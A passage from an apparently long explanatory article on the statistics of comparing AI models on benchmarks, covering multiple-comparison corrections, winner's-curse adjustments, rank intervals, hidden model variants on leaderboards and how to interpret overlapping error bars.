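The answer depends on what would change if someone built the benchmark again. A new version of DROP would have new passages, so the luck of which passages it includes is a genuine source of error. A new version of MMLU-Pro would probably have new questions in the same 14 subjects. In that case the subjects are strata, which are fixed groups that every version of the test contains. The standard error then comes only from the choice of questions within each subject:

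$$SE_{\text{stratified}} = \sqrt{\sum_h w_h^2\, SE_h^2}$$

where *w*ₕ is the share of questions in subject *h* and SEₕ is the standard error of the gap in that subject. This is usually slightly smaller than the ordinary standard error, because differences between subjects no longer count as noise.

Treating the subjects as clusters suits a broader claim, that the fourth-ranked model would also beat the fifth in subjects that MMLU-Pro doesn't cover. Fourteen subjects are a small sample for that claim, and by Kotawala's formula, no number of extra questions in them would resolve the 6.6-point lead, because the required number grows with cluster size. That result is reasonable for a prediction about new subjects but makes no sense for a claim about these 14. Even for new subjects the calculation is rough, since nobody drew the 14 at random from all subjects.

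The case for clustering by difficulty is much weaker. Kotawala sorted the questions into quartiles by how many of the ten models answered them correctly. Every version of a benchmark has exactly four difficulty quartiles, so there is no wider population of quartiles to sample from.

The quartiles also come from the same scores that the analysis compares. If nearly all ten models get a question right, or nearly all get it wrong, there is little room for a gap between any two of them. Gaps therefore tend to be smaller in the easiest and hardest quartiles than in the middle two, and the formula treats this pattern as clustering. Suppose A leads B by 10 points in each of the two middle quartiles and by 0 in the other two, for an average lead of 5 points. Treating the quartiles as a sample of four clusters gives a standard error of 2.9 points, so the lead is not significant, and adding questions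 would not change that. Treating them as strata in a benchmark of this size gives a standard error of roughly 0.45 points, which puts the lead about 11 standard errors from zero.

The count of nine unresolved gaps is therefore poor evidence that MMLU-Pro can't separate these models. The count of six is the answer to a real question, but not the one most readers of a ranking have in mind. Kotawala fairly describes the whole exercise as a sensitivity analysis.

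Mandujano Reyes also treated MMLU-Pro's subjects as random draws but found almost no effect on the standard errors of the gaps. His statistical model allows a subject to be harder or easier for all the AI models by the same amount, which cancels out of every comparison. It has no term for a subject that suits one AI model better than another, which is the variation Kotawala measured.

In a table of category scores, the categories are fixed because readers want results for law and physics specifically. A larger lead in one than in the other is a finding, and the only clustering that each category's standard error should account for is within that category, such as among questions on the same legal case.

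### Errors shared between comparisons

Once each standard error is right, the size of the correction depends on how the errors of different intervals are related. Bonferroni is valid regardless. Gelman, Hill and Yajima share the mistaken belief that it requires independent tests. This belief probably comes from the 64% calculation, which does assume independence and is often presented alongside Bonferroni.

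This table shows how much wider than necessary Bonferroni makes 20 intervals when every pair of errors has the same correlation:

| Correlation between errors | Chance of any miss, uncorrected | Chance of any miss, Bonferroni | Multiplier that gives exactly 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 64% | 4.9% | 3.02 |
| 0.5 | 42% | 3.6% | 2.91 |
| 0.9 | 16% | 1.2% | 2.48 |
| 1 | 5% | 0.25% | 1.96 |

If the errors have a correlation of 0.5, an analyst who knew the correlation exactly could make the intervals only 4% narrower than Bonferroni's. The intervals could be much narrower only if the errors were almost perfectly correlated. Without any correction, there is still a 42% chance at a correlation of 0.5 that at least one interval misses the true value.

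The derivation of the Šidák correction assumes independence, but Zbyněk Šidák proved in 1967 that its intervals, which are slightly narrower than Bonferroni's, keep at least their stated joint coverage under any correlation if they are two-sided and the estimates are normally distributed. Hemerik's warning about negatively correlated p-values applies to other cases, such as some one-sided tests.

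Comparisons that share a model have correlated errors. If model A happened to score too high on this set of questions, its leads over B and C are both too large. When the models' scores are equally variable and equally correlated, the errors of A − B and A − C have a correlation of 0.5. This correlation is why the uncorrected tests in Mandujano Reyes's simulation produced false winners less often than independent tests would.

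### Hard categories can still have independent errors

Categories are different from pairs of models. Law and physics scores are usually correlated across models because strong models do well in both. This correlation is between true accuracies, and we can't infer from it whether the errors are correlated.

Suppose a model's true accuracy is 40% in both law and physics, and the evaluator draws 200 questions for each subject separately. If the law questions drawn are unusually difficult, the law score will be too low, but the draw of physics questions is unaffected. The errors in the two scores are therefore independent, even though both subjects are hard for the model. The errors in the gap between A and B are also independent across categories. For a table of 20 categories with separate questions, the 64% figure is therefore about right, and an analyst has no correlation to exploit.

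Categories that reuse the same material are an exception. If a report splits MGSM by language, each score covers 250 distinct problems, so translations of the same problem no longer form clusters within a score. But every language uses the same 250 problems, so a hard set lowers all ten scores. The intra-cluster correlation of 0.28 is then roughly the correlation between the errors in any two languages' scores. By the table above, that is too weak to justify much narrower intervals.

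Prompt format can affect scores in every category at once. Li and Ni (2026), in *Measured or Real?*, tested 15 open models on 2,365 science questions from ARC-Easy. Without examples in the prompt, Llama-3.2-3B beat Qwen2-1.5B by 3.8 points, but with two solved examples before each question it lost by 16.6. Llama's average accuracy fell from 88.5% to 67.7%. When Li and Ni presented the same two examples as earlier turns in a chat, in a smaller test, its accuracy returned to about 89%. If a report used the lower-scoring format throughout, Llama would probably look weak in many categories for a reason unrelated to any of them.

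Whether a prompt's effect on accuracy counts as an error depends on the claim. Li and Ni distinguish features that a report names, such as "two-shot accuracy", from those it leaves unstated, such as the exact wording of the instructions. They treat each named setting as a separate question with its own true value, and average over the unstated ones. The prompt's effect is part of the true value if the claim is about accuracy under that exact prompt, but if the claim is about how good the model is at law, the effect is an error that may recur in all 20 categories.

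Wider intervals don't solve this problem, because their width comes from the variation between questions. Li and Ni compared each model with itself, using one half of their prompt variations against the other half, so any declared winner was a false positive. Even with simultaneous intervals, a comparison that averaged over the number of examples declared a winner in 18.7% of these tests. Requiring the same winner with and without examples reduced this to 3.6%.

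An AI judge that grades every category creates a similar problem. Judges often favour longer answers, so a model that writes at length could gain points in every category. Arawjo found that close agreement between a judge and human graders does not prevent false positives. On five-point ratings, they were most common when agreement was between 0.80 and 0.90 on standard scales, a range researchers usually describe as almost perfect. A Bonferroni correction would not remove the judge's bias, because it only widens the interval around the biased estimate. Researchers can instead have people grade a random sample of the answers, then use those grades to estimate the bias and subtract it.

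### How max-t works

Max-t methods replace the Bonferroni multiplier with one that takes the correlations into account. Li and Ni use a standard version for all 105 pairs of their 15 models on ARC-Easy. They compare each pair with and without examples in the prompt, which makes 210 intervals. The method has five steps:

1. For each question and each of the 210 comparisons, compute the gap between the two models, averaged over 16 versions of the prompt.
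2. Average each comparison's gaps over the 2,365 questions and compute the paired standard error.
3. Calculate the correlation between every two comparisons from their question-by-question gaps.
4. Simulate 10,000 sets of 210 standardized errors with those correlations, and record the largest error in each set, ignoring its sign.
5. Take the value that 95% of these largest errors fall below. Each interval is the observed gap plus or minus this value times its standard error.

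The name comes from step 4, which uses the maximum of many *t* statistics (estimates divided by their standard errors). If the largest of the 210 errors is below the multiplier, all the others are too, so all 210 intervals contain their true values.

The max-t multiplier on ARC-Easy was 3.51, compared with 3.68 for Bonferroni with 210 intervals. Max-t therefore made the intervals about 4% narrower, as adding about 9% more questions would. On three other benchmarks, with 110 intervals each, the max-t multipliers were between 3.34 and 3.38, compared with 3.51 for Bonferroni.

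This gain is small given how much the comparisons overlap. All 210 gaps can be calculated from just 28 differences, 14 for each prompt setting, because the differences between one model and each of the other 14 determine the rest. But the multiplier grows very slowly with the number of comparisons. Bonferroni would give a multiplier of 3.51 for about 113 intervals, so the correlations cut the effective number of comparisons nearly in half but barely change the widths.

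Li and Ni tested the method on data with no real differences. When they shuffled the model labels within each question, at least one false difference appeared in 5.0% to 7.0% of the 200 shuffled datasets, depending on the benchmark. In a separate simulation of 2,000 benchmarks, the rate was 4.3%. Both results are consistent with the 5% target, but each benchmark had more than 2,000 questions, which favours a method that relies on the normal approximation.

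### What happens with few questions

Arawjo tested simultaneous intervals under much harder conditions, with 15 to 100 questions and 3 to 20 models or prompts. The simulations covered right-or-wrong answers, continuous scores and five-point ratings. Max-t worked about as well as Bonferroni and Šidák for continuous scores and ratings. For right-or-wrong answers with real differences between the models, max-t's intervals were all correct at once in only 86% of runs on average, and 3.3% in the worst scenario. Šidák's averaged 98% and never fell below 92%.

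The worst failures occurred with sparse or lopsided results, such as when two models both pass nearly every question. The likely cause is that this version of max-t estimates uncertainty with the bootstrap, which repeatedly resamples the observed questions and recomputes the gap between the models each time. If the models scored the same on each of the 15 questions in a sample, the gap is zero in every resample, so the interval has zero width and misses any real difference.

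Arawjo's results for single comparisons support this explanation. Without any correction for multiple comparisons, ordinary bootstrap intervals for right-or-wrong answers contained the true gap only 78% of the time on average, and 1% in the worst case. The Bonferroni and Šidák methods in the simulations used the better Bonett-Price interval, which contained the true gap 98% of the time on average and never less than 92%, so the test compared different basic intervals as well as different corrections. It is strong evidence against bootstrap max-t for small sets of right-or-wrong answers, but it doesn't show that accounting for correlation is itself a mistake. Arawjo recommends Šidák below 100 questions and notes that max-t gets closer to its target coverage at around 200.

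In these simulations, the Šidák intervals were on average 2% to 9% narrower than the Bonferroni intervals, depending on the type of data, but the difference between the formulas accounts for only a few tenths of a percent. For right-or-wrong answers, the narrower Šidák intervals also contained the true values slightly more often, which could not happen if both methods had widened the same intervals on the same data. Something other than the correction must have differed between them, so this result should not guide the choice of method.

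Arawjo also compared corrections for p-values, using up to 1,000 questions, by how often the truly best model came out significantly different from every other model. For right-or-wrong answers, this happened in 21.0% of runs with Bonferroni, 21.9% with Holm, and 22.8% with Romano–Wolf, which combines max-t with Holm's step-by-step approach.

Shaffer's method also reached 22.8%, without estimating any correlations. It improves on Holm by using the logical relationships between comparisons. With three models, if A and B differ, C cannot equal both. Once a test has established that A and B differ, at most one of the two remaining comparisons can produce a false positive, so Shaffer tests the next one at 5% where Holm would use 2.5%. For continuous scores, Shaffer and Romano–Wolf were again within a tenth of a percentage point of each other, and about two points ahead of Bonferroni.

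## When readers pick out the best model or the most striking category

Suppose models A and B are equally good in all 20 categories, and a reader looks for the category where A has its largest lead. The largest of 20 independent, normally distributed errors averages 1.87 standard errors above zero. With 200 questions per category and a correlation of about one half between the models' answers, the standard error of the gap in scores is 3.2 points, so the reader will typically find a category where A leads by about 6 points by chance alone.

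The pointwise interval around that lead covers the true gap of zero only 60% of the time, not 95%. It misses zero whenever the largest lead exceeds 1.96 standard errors. Each of the 20 categories has a 2.5% chance of producing a lead that big, so coverage is 0.975^20. If the reader picks the largest gap in either direction, coverage drops to 36%.

| Categories to pick from | Average size of A's largest lead | Coverage of the pointwise interval around it |
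|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 points | 95% |
| 5 | 3.8 points | 88% |
| 10 | 5.0 points | 78% |
| 20 | 6.1 points | 60% |
| 50 | 7.3 points | 28% |

Each of the 20 intervals has 95% coverage for its own category. But a reader who picks out the highest-scoring category will tend to pick one whose score was raised by chance.

The overstatement is smaller when the true gaps differ a lot across categories. If they follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 2 points, A's largest measured lead exceeds the true lead in that category by about 5 points on average. With a standard deviation of 6 points, the excess is just under 3, because the category with the largest measured lead is more likely to have a large true lead.

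### How much luck is in a winning score

The same thing happens when people rank models. Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026), in *SOTA or Luck?*, estimated this "winner's curse" on 14 public benchmarks. One was SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software repair tasks, with results for 173 entries. (An entry is a model together with the software that runs it as an agent.)

Their method draws 268 of the 500 tasks at random, with repeats allowed, and ranks the entries again on that draw. It then records how far the new winner's score on the draw exceeds its score on all 500 tasks. The average excess over 5,000 draws, scaled down to allow for the smaller number of tasks, estimates how much luck raised the winning score. Drawing fewer than 500 tasks matters when entries are nearly tied, because a full-size draw would treat the small observed gaps between them as real, although those gaps are partly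 noise.

The two tied leaders scored 79.2%, and the estimated overstatement was 0.9 points. The top score on this benchmark rose 13 times during 2025, and seven of those rises were smaller than 0.9 points. The comparison is rough because luck had also inflated each previous leader's score.

The LiveBench results are closer to the case of a category table, because Xu and colleagues analysed three of its categories both separately and together, each time with the same 81 models:

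| LiveBench questions | Number of tasks | Estimated overstatement of the top score | Models in the leading group |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three categories | 318 | 0.1 points | 1 |
| Language | 140 | 1.9 points | 4 |
| Coding | 128 | 1.1 points | 2 |
| Instruction following | 50 | 3.9 points | 19 |

The overall winner is clear, and its score barely needs adjusting. But in instruction following, the top score is almost 4 points too high by this estimate, and 19 models share the lead. If a report names a winner in each category, several of those claims will therefore be much less certain than its overall ranking.

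Xu and colleagues checked the adjustment by splitting each benchmark's tasks in half, choosing the winner on one half and rescoring it on the other. Across the 14 benchmarks, the adjustment reduced the average error in the winner's score from 2.4 points to 0.7. In simulations with known true scores, it reduced the average overstatement from 1.4 points to 0.2. Xu and colleagues warn that the method can leave some bias or overcorrect when the true gaps between models are about as large as the noise.

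### Which models could be the best

An adjusted score still doesn't establish which model is best. Multiple comparisons with the best (MCB) replaces the single winner with a set of models that has at least a 95% chance of containing the truly best one. Kim and Ramdas (2025), in *Locally minimax optimal and dimension-agnostic discrete argmin inference*, trace the problem to work by Robert Bechhofer and Shanti Gupta in the 1950s.

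A simple version drops any model that at least one rival beats significantly. Each of the nine models has eight rivals, so a Bonferroni correction sets the significance level for each comparison at 5%/8. The tests are one-sided, since a model should be dropped only for being worse, and the resulting multiplier is 2.50. With a standard error of 3.2 points, a model stays in the set unless some rival leads it by more than 8.1 points.

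Correcting for all 36 pairs of models would require a multiplier of 3.20. MCB can use a smaller one because its guarantee covers only the mistake of dropping the best model from the set, and only that model's eight comparisons with the others can cause that mistake. The set therefore gives no assurance about the order of the other models.

If several models tie for best, Kim and Ramdas distinguish three meanings of "containing the best": a 95% chance that the set includes at least one of the tied models, a 95% chance for each tied model that the set includes it, and a 95% chance that the set includes them all. Their method is mainly designed to achieve the second. To test whether a given model could be the best, they use half of the questions to find that model's strongest rival and the other half to compare the two. Because the second half involves only one comparison, the threshold doesn't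 rise with the number of models.

Using half the questions for the comparison makes its standard error about 1.4 times as large. With nine models, this makes the split test slightly less powerful than Bonferroni. For an 80% chance of dropping an inferior model, the split test needs a true gap of 3.5 full-sample standard errors between that model and its strongest rival, while Bonferroni needs 3.3. With 173 models, Bonferroni needs about 4.3, but the split test still needs only 3.5 if the first half of the questions identifies the right rival.

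*The Leaderboard Lottery*, a paper listed by the machine learning conference ICML, applies MCB to language models. On data calibrated to version 2 of the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of open models, the reported winner was the best model only 0 to 58% of the time, depending on the task. The 95% MCB sets contained 8 to 35 models.

These figures come from resampling the prompts in six tasks calibrated to the leaderboard. They aren't based on real winners that turned out to be wrong, because nobody knows which model on a real leaderboard is truly best. The paper also tests the method on synthetic data and finds the same instability in a simulation of Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote on which of two models gave the better answer.

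A ranking by score carries no 95% guarantee, though the paper compares the 0 to 58% with a nominal 95%. The figure is also bound to be low when models are close. If 20 models are almost exactly equal, the top scorer will be the true best only about 5% of the time, and someone who adopts it will lose almost nothing. The large MCB sets are more informative for a buyer, who could choose the cheapest model in the set without contradicting the benchmark. Some models in the set may still be clearly worse than the best, because a model can stay in when there is too little data to exclude it.

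### Which ranks a model could hold

Readers interested in a model outside the top few need a different summary, the rank interval, which gives the positions that the model could plausibly hold. If three of 14 rivals are significantly better than a model and five are significantly worse, its true rank is between fourth and tenth.

The family of comparisons to correct for depends on how readers will use the intervals. An interval for one model chosen in advance needs correction only for that model's comparisons. Simultaneous intervals, which are meant to cover the ranks of all 15 models together, need correction across all 210 one-sided comparisons. Neuhof and Benjamini (2026), in *Quantifying Ranking Uncertainty in LLM Benchmarks*, point out that only the simultaneous intervals remain valid if someone picks a model after seeing the ranking.

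They applied rank intervals with Holm's correction to the results of 15 models on MMLU, using 100 questions from each of 57 subjects and 100 different prompt wordings. When they treated each model's 570,000 answers as independent observations, its interval contained a single rank. That precision depends on the independence assumption and applies only to this exact set of questions and prompts.

When they instead treated the 57 subjects as a sample of possible subjects, the intervals overlapped, and three different models could have been fourth from the top. Treating the prompts as the sample gave almost the same clear ranking as treating the individual answers as the sample, even with only 57 prompts. The models' relative performance therefore varied more from subject to subject than from prompt to prompt. The wider intervals from the subject analysis suit predictions about subjects outside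 MMLU, for the same reason that Kotawala's clustering by subject does.

Rankings within single subjects were much less clear. In virology, nearly all the models were statistically indistinguishable, while in clinical knowledge they fell into several distinct groups. Neuhof and Benjamini called a subject non-informative if at least 14 of the 15 models could rank in the top three, and 27 of the 57 subjects met that definition. But with 100 questions per subject, models can differ by several points without the test detecting it, so some models may still be better than others in a non-informative subject.

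Dropping those 27 subjects and ranking the models on the other 30 is another kind of selection, because chance affects which subjects appear to separate the models. Neuhof and Benjamini account for this by allocating 30% of the error allowance to the filtering and 70% to the final ranking. They also suggest splitting the data. Splitting the questions is safer, because the luck that gets a subject through the filter then can't also affect the ranking.

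A companion paper, *Rank Intervals for Leaderboards* (Neuhof and Benjamini, 2026), uses the subject rankings to forecast a range meant to contain each model's true rank in a new subject. Neuhof and Benjamini start with a 95% rank interval for each model in each subject. With 47 MMLU subjects and the settings they chose, a model's forecast runs from the 12th lowest of its intervals' lower ends to the 12th highest of their upper ends.

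They tested the forecasts on ten held-back subjects, and coverage met the guaranteed level for every model. That level was only 45%, because they had allowed a 50% error rate at this stage plus 5% for the subject intervals. Such a forecast therefore shows where a model usually ranks, but leaves out many of the subjects in which the model does unusually well or badly.

In the paper's simulations where some models were truly tied, subject intervals from an ordinary bootstrap contained the true ranks only 66% of the time, while those based on corrected pairwise tests did so 98% of the time. The bootstrap has trouble with ties because a tied model's true rank is a range of positions, and the bootstrap tends to reproduce the order that happened to appear in the data. Xu and colleagues use smaller resamples to reduce this problem, but their leading group of 13 entries on SWE-bench Verified comes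 from 80% intervals and grows to 24 with 95% intervals.

### Intervals for highlighted categories

Rank intervals and MCB are for comparing many models. When a report compares only models A and B and highlights a few categories, readers want to know how large the gaps in those categories are. Benjamini and Yekutieli (2005), in *False discovery rate-adjusted multiple confidence intervals for selected parameters*, proposed controlling the false coverage rate, the expected share of highlighted intervals that miss their true values. The share counts as zero if the report highlights nothing.

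If a report highlights *R* of *m* categories, each highlighted category gets an interval with confidence level

$$1 - \frac{R \times 5\%}{m}$$

For three categories out of 20, this is 99.25%. The width depends on how selective the report is:

| Categories highlighted out of 20 | Confidence level for each | Multiplier | Interval for a gap with SE of 3.2 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.75% | 3.02 | ±9.8 points |
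| 3 | 99.25% | 2.67 | ±8.7 points |
| 10 | 97.5% | 2.24 | ±7.3 points |
| 20 | 95% | 1.96 | ±6.4 points |

Highlighting one category gives the Bonferroni interval, and highlighting all 20 gives the ordinary one, because no selection has been made in that case.

The proof is short when the category errors are independent. Suppose the report highlights *R* categories, including law. The law interval then has an error allowance of *R* × 5%/20. If it misses, it adds 1/*R* to the share of highlighted intervals that are wrong. The two *R*s cancel, so law contributes at most 5%/20 to the expected share, and the 20 categories together contribute at most 5%.

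The *R*s cancel only if the number of highlighted categories doesn't depend on law's own result, as long as law remains among them. "The three largest gaps" and "every gap above 8 points" both meet this condition. A rule that highlights law alone if A's lead there is very large, and otherwise adds a few more categories, does not. Picking whatever makes the best story also fails the condition, because nobody can say what the same person would have picked from other data.

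The guarantee is also an average over the highlighted categories. Suppose A and B are equally good in every category and the report highlights the three largest gaps in either direction. With 99.25% intervals, the highlighted intervals miss the true difference 5% of the time on average, as intended. But most of the misses are on the largest gap, whose interval misses 14% of the time. A journalist who reads the three highlighted results and writes about the most dramatic one makes a further selection that the method doesn't cover.

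Simultaneous intervals account for a reader's choice of model or category, because their guarantee holds for any interval the reader picks. *Confidence Intervals for Selected Parameters* (2019) explains that 95% coverage after selection doesn't imply this stronger guarantee. In the example with three highlighted categories, the stronger guarantee widens the intervals from plus or minus 8.7 points to plus or minus 9.8.

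### Variants that nobody published

All these methods require the analyst to know how many results the winner was chosen from. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that a few developers could privately test several versions of a model on Chatbot Arena and publish only the best score. At the extreme, Meta tested 27 private variants before it released Llama 4.

This inflates a score less when the variants tend to get the same questions right and wrong, because their scores then tend to be too high or too low together. If 27 equally good variants had independent errors, the best score would be about two standard errors too high on average. If their errors had a correlation of 0.9, it would be about 0.6 standard errors too high.

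Yang and Chen (2026), in *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?*, calculate how many hidden variants there could have been before a published lead stopped being significant, given a minimum correlation between the variants. Outsiders can use this result without knowing the actual number of variants. In the paper's examples, 27 correlated variants required the same threshold as 5 to 19 independent ones.

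The correlation is hard to determine because it depends on how it is calculated. For one family of related models that Yang and Chen trained, it was 0.90 across all questions pooled but 0.46 for the score that the leaderboard would use. The leaderboard weights each benchmark equally, and the smallest benchmark contributes most of the noise in the average. In this family, GSM8K supplied under 9% of the questions but about 91% of the variance, and the variants' answers agreed much less on GSM8K than on MMLU. When Yang and Chen resampled whole MMLU subjects instead of single questions, the correlation rose to 0.92.

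They then examined the 394 gaps between neighbours on the first version of the Open LLM Leaderboard. Only three were significant, even without allowing for hidden variants. This is partly because neighbours in a ranking of 395 models are bound to be close, and models 50 places apart may well be distinguishable. One of the three was the top model's lead, at 2.6 standard errors. With 27 hidden variants, that lead would remain significant only if the correlation between every pair of variants were at least 0.69, or 0.85 after allowing for uncertainty in the other inputs.

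Hidden variants affect category tables too. If a developer tests 27 variants in 20 categories and publishes the one with the most impressive results, the family contains 540 gaps, of which readers see 20. A Bonferroni correction for all 540 would raise the multiplier from 3.02 to 3.91 and widen each interval from ±9.8 points to ±12.7. The developer could make that correction, but outsiders don't know how many gaps to correct for. Cohere, the AI company that published a summary of *The Leaderboard Illusion*, recommends that developers disclose all their attempts and that every submission be final.

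### Leaderboards that keep growing

Choosing when to stop is another form of selection. An evaluator may check the results after every batch of questions and stop once the ranking looks clear. Khosravi and Huo (2026), in *Rank Confidence Sequences*, simulated six equally accurate models and examined the ranking 200 times as the answers came in. Standard rank methods set to a 5% error rate produced at least one false statement in 30% to 51% of runs, because they correct for comparing many models but not for checking the results repeatedly.

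Their alternative measures evidence by the winnings of an imaginary gambler. To test whether A is better than B, the gambler starts with one unit of money and bets part of it on A outscoring B on each new question. If A is not better, the bets are fair or unfavourable, and the chance that the money ever reaches 20 units is at most 5%, however often anyone checks. Six models give 30 one-sided comparisons, so a Bonferroni correction would require the money to reach 600 units in each. Khosravi and Huo's method confirms every difference that this rule would, and sometimes more, because it rules out whole orderings of the models instead of testing each pair separately.

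The method requires a fixed list of models, but most public leaderboards keep adding new ones. *Anytime-Valid LLM Leaderboards via Benchmark-weighted and Block-Factorized e-Processes* (2026) handles additions by dividing the error allowance in advance. For example, the first version could use 2.5%, the next model 1.25%, the one after that 0.625%, and so on, for a total of no more than 5%. Each new model's comparisons use only its own share, so adding a model can't undo an earlier finding that a gap was significant.

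This stability makes it harder to rank models that are added later. If the shares halve each time, the tenth new model gets an allowance of about 0.002% and needs overwhelming evidence to be ranked above any other. Shares that shrink more slowly would leave more for later models but less for the early comparisons. The guarantee also assumes that models are added for outside reasons, such as a new release, and not because someone looked at the certified ranking and chose what to add. The paper's own experiments use the whole allowance on the first version, so they don't show how much power the later stages have.

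### Whether selection settles the dispute

Selection is the strongest argument for correction, but it applies only to claims about winners and extremes. A law firm that chose its category in advance still gets 95% coverage from the pointwise interval. That 95% is an average over all possible test results, including those in which law looks unremarkable. If A and B are equally good in every category, the law interval lies entirely above the true gap 2.5% of the time. In about four fifths of those cases, law is also A's best category. So a firm that chose law in advance and then finds that it is A's best result out of 20 still has some reason to suspect luck. Choosing the category in advance controls the firm's error rate over many such decisions, but the other 19 results are still relevant to this one.

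A publisher that prints all 20 categories in alphabetical order and highlights none might argue that it has made no selection. Supporters of correction reply that readers will select anyway. How readers select also affects who is misled. If 20 customers each read the row for their own field, on average about one will rely on an interval that misses the true value. If all 20 instead hear about A's largest lead, and the models are really equal, there is a 40% chance that the same wrong interval misleads all of them.

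This is a good reason to offer simultaneous intervals with a public table, but they solve only part of the problem. If A's largest lead is 6 points and the true gap is zero, the Bonferroni interval runs from about −4 to 16. It correctly includes zero, but people will still quote the 6-point lead. Partial pooling would shrink that estimate, and a second test on new questions would replace it with one unaffected by the selection.

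## What overlapping intervals show and do not show

Many benchmark charts show an error bar around each model's score. When the bars are 95% intervals, a gap between two models' bars is good evidence of a real difference, but overlap is not evidence of a tie, though people tend to read it that way.

### One gap under every rule

Suppose model A scores 70% and model B scores 78% on the same 200 law questions. Both models get the same 128 questions right and the same 32 wrong. Only B is right on another 28, and only A is right on the remaining 12. These counts give a correlation of about 0.5 between the two models' question scores.

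Model A's 95% interval runs from 63.6% to 76.4%, and model B's runs from 72.3% to 83.7%. They overlap by about 4 points, so a reader who judges by overlap would call the models tied.

The 95% interval for the paired difference, however, excludes zero. B leads by 8 points with a standard error of 3.1, so the interval runs from 1.9 to 14.1 points, and the p-value is about 0.01. A law firm that cared only about the law category from the start could reasonably conclude that B is better at law.

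With a Bonferroni correction for 20 categories, the interval for B's lead in law becomes −1.4 to 17.4. This includes zero, so a developer listing every category in which B wins can't include law. An analyst who has only the two scores can't use pairing and gets an uncorrected interval of −0.6 to 16.6, with a p-value of about 0.07.

### How far apart two intervals must be

Two 95% intervals separate when the gap between the scores exceeds

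$$1.96\,(SE_A + SE_B)$$

The difference between two scores is significant at the 5% level if it is more than 1.96 times its standard error. That standard error is never larger than the sum of the two scores' standard errors, so scores whose 95% intervals don't overlap always differ significantly, though scores whose intervals overlap can also differ significantly.

If both scores have the same standard error, the intervals separate at a gap of 3.92 standard errors. By the paired formula, the test needs 1.96 × √(2(1 − *r*)), where *r* is the correlation between the models' question scores. That is 2.77 for unpaired scores and 1.96 when the correlation is 0.5. The last column of this table gives the gaps for two models that score around 70% on 200 questions:

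| Rule for declaring a difference | Gap needed, in standard errors of one score | Gap needed, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Paired test, correlation 0.5 | 1.96 | 6.4 |
| Bars of one standard error don't overlap | 2.00 | 6.5 |
| Unpaired test | 2.77 | 9.0 |
| Paired test, correlation 0.5, Bonferroni for 20 categories | 3.02 | 9.8 |
| 95% intervals don't overlap | 3.92 | 12.7 |
| Bonferroni intervals for 20 categories don't overlap | 6.05 | 19.6 |

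In *On judging the significance of differences by examining the overlap*, Schenker and Gentleman (2001) compared the overlap rule with the standard test for independent estimates. The overlap rule produces fewer false positives but misses more real differences. They advise against using it as a formal test unless the analyst knows its defects and lacks the information for a better test.

For independent scores, the p-value is about 0.006 when two 95% intervals just touch. *Contrasting Diversity Values*, an ecology paper, found a similar result in simulations. In a typical set of 10,000 runs, 95% intervals overlapped 99.5% of the time, so treating non-overlap as a significant difference gave a false positive rate of about 0.5%. Using 84% intervals came closest to matching a test at the 5% level.

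Pairing makes the overlap rule even stricter. At a correlation of 0.5, intervals that just touch correspond to a p-value of about 0.00009. A Bonferroni correction would be that strict only for a family of more than 500 comparisons. Someone who judges differences in a category table by overlap is therefore correcting much more than 20 categories require.

The rule suits some data, such as polls of two-candidate races. Correll and Gleicher (2014), in *Error Bars Considered Harmful*, report that the Associated Press advised journalists to say a candidate is leading only if the lead is more than twice the poll's margin of error. In a two-candidate race, any share of the vote that one candidate gains is lost by the other, so the correlation is −1 and the formula gives exactly 3.92 standard errors, which is twice the margin of error. Benchmark scores usually have a positive correlation, so the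 rule is far too strict for them.

*Inference by Eye* (Cumming and Finch, 2005) gives a better rule for independent groups. Two means differ at about the 5% level if their 95% intervals overlap by no more than half the average margin of error, which is the distance from the mean to the end of the interval. In the law example, the overlap is 68% of the average margin, so the difference is not significant under this rule, which agrees with the unpaired p-value of 0.07.

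They warn against applying this rule to paired data, because the margin of error for the difference can be anywhere from almost zero to the sum of the two separate margins, depending on the correlation. For benchmarks, Wang found that correlations are often close to 0.5. At that correlation, and with similar standard errors, a difference is significant when each model's score lies outside the other's interval. A and B meet this condition, because B's 78% is above A's upper end of 76.4%, and A's 70% is below B's lower end of 72.3%. This is only a rough guide, as Kotawala's data include pairs of neighbours with very different correlations.

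### Bars of one standard error

Arawjo writes in *Why AI developers should use confidence intervals, not standard errors* that when AI labs draw error bars, the bars almost always extend one standard error in each direction, which makes them shorter than 95% intervals. Some have no clear label. The only exception Arawjo came across is METR, a group that evaluates AI models, which uses clearly labelled 95% intervals.

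Whether error bars overlap depends on what they represent, so the label matters. In the law example, bars of one standard error run from 66.8% to 73.2% for A and from 75.1% to 80.9% for B. These bars do not overlap, but the 95% intervals for the same scores do.

When error bars of one standard error just touch, the p-value for independent scores is about 0.16. If two models are equally good, a reader who declares a winner whenever these bars don't overlap will be wrong about 16% of the time. Over 20 independent categories, the chance of at least one false winner is about 97%. Cumming and Finch recommend looking for a gap between the bars at least one standard error wide.

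On a shared set of questions, the same bars work surprisingly well. With a correlation of 0.5, the p-value when the bars just touch is 0.046, almost exactly the usual threshold. This match is a coincidence that depends on the correlation; at 0.3, the p-value is 0.09. The bars also don't correct for multiple comparisons, so even at a correlation of 0.5, the chance of at least one false winner in 20 categories is about 61%.

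Arawjo's article begins with a chart in which GPT-5.5 seems to be the clear winner because its error bar doesn't overlap the others. The bars do overlap when doubled to approximate 95% intervals, and Arawjo presents this overlap as a correction to that impression. But the overlap doesn't show that the lead is insignificant. If the models answered the same questions and their scores have a correlation of at least 0.5, a lead large enough to keep the original bars from overlapping is significant before any correction for multiple comparisons.

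Arawjo notes that a difference can be significant even when the intervals overlap slightly, but suggests that the extra caution of judging by overlap may be justified because benchmarks measure real performance imperfectly. This caution reduces the risk of declaring a winner when there is no real difference, but makes it more likely that readers will miss a real one.

### Why one error bar per model is not enough

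An evaluator could try to choose bar lengths that make the overlap rule correct. Corotto recommends this approach in *Comparative Confidence Intervals*, and its mathematics goes back to Tukey. If the scores have equal standard errors, the bars would be 83% intervals for independent scores, 67% intervals for a correlation of 0.5, and 34% intervals for a correlation of 0.9.

This works if every pair of models has about the same correlation. It can fail in Wang's example, where models B and B′ are very similar to each other but very different from A. The gap between B and B′ then has a much smaller standard error than the gap between A and either of them.

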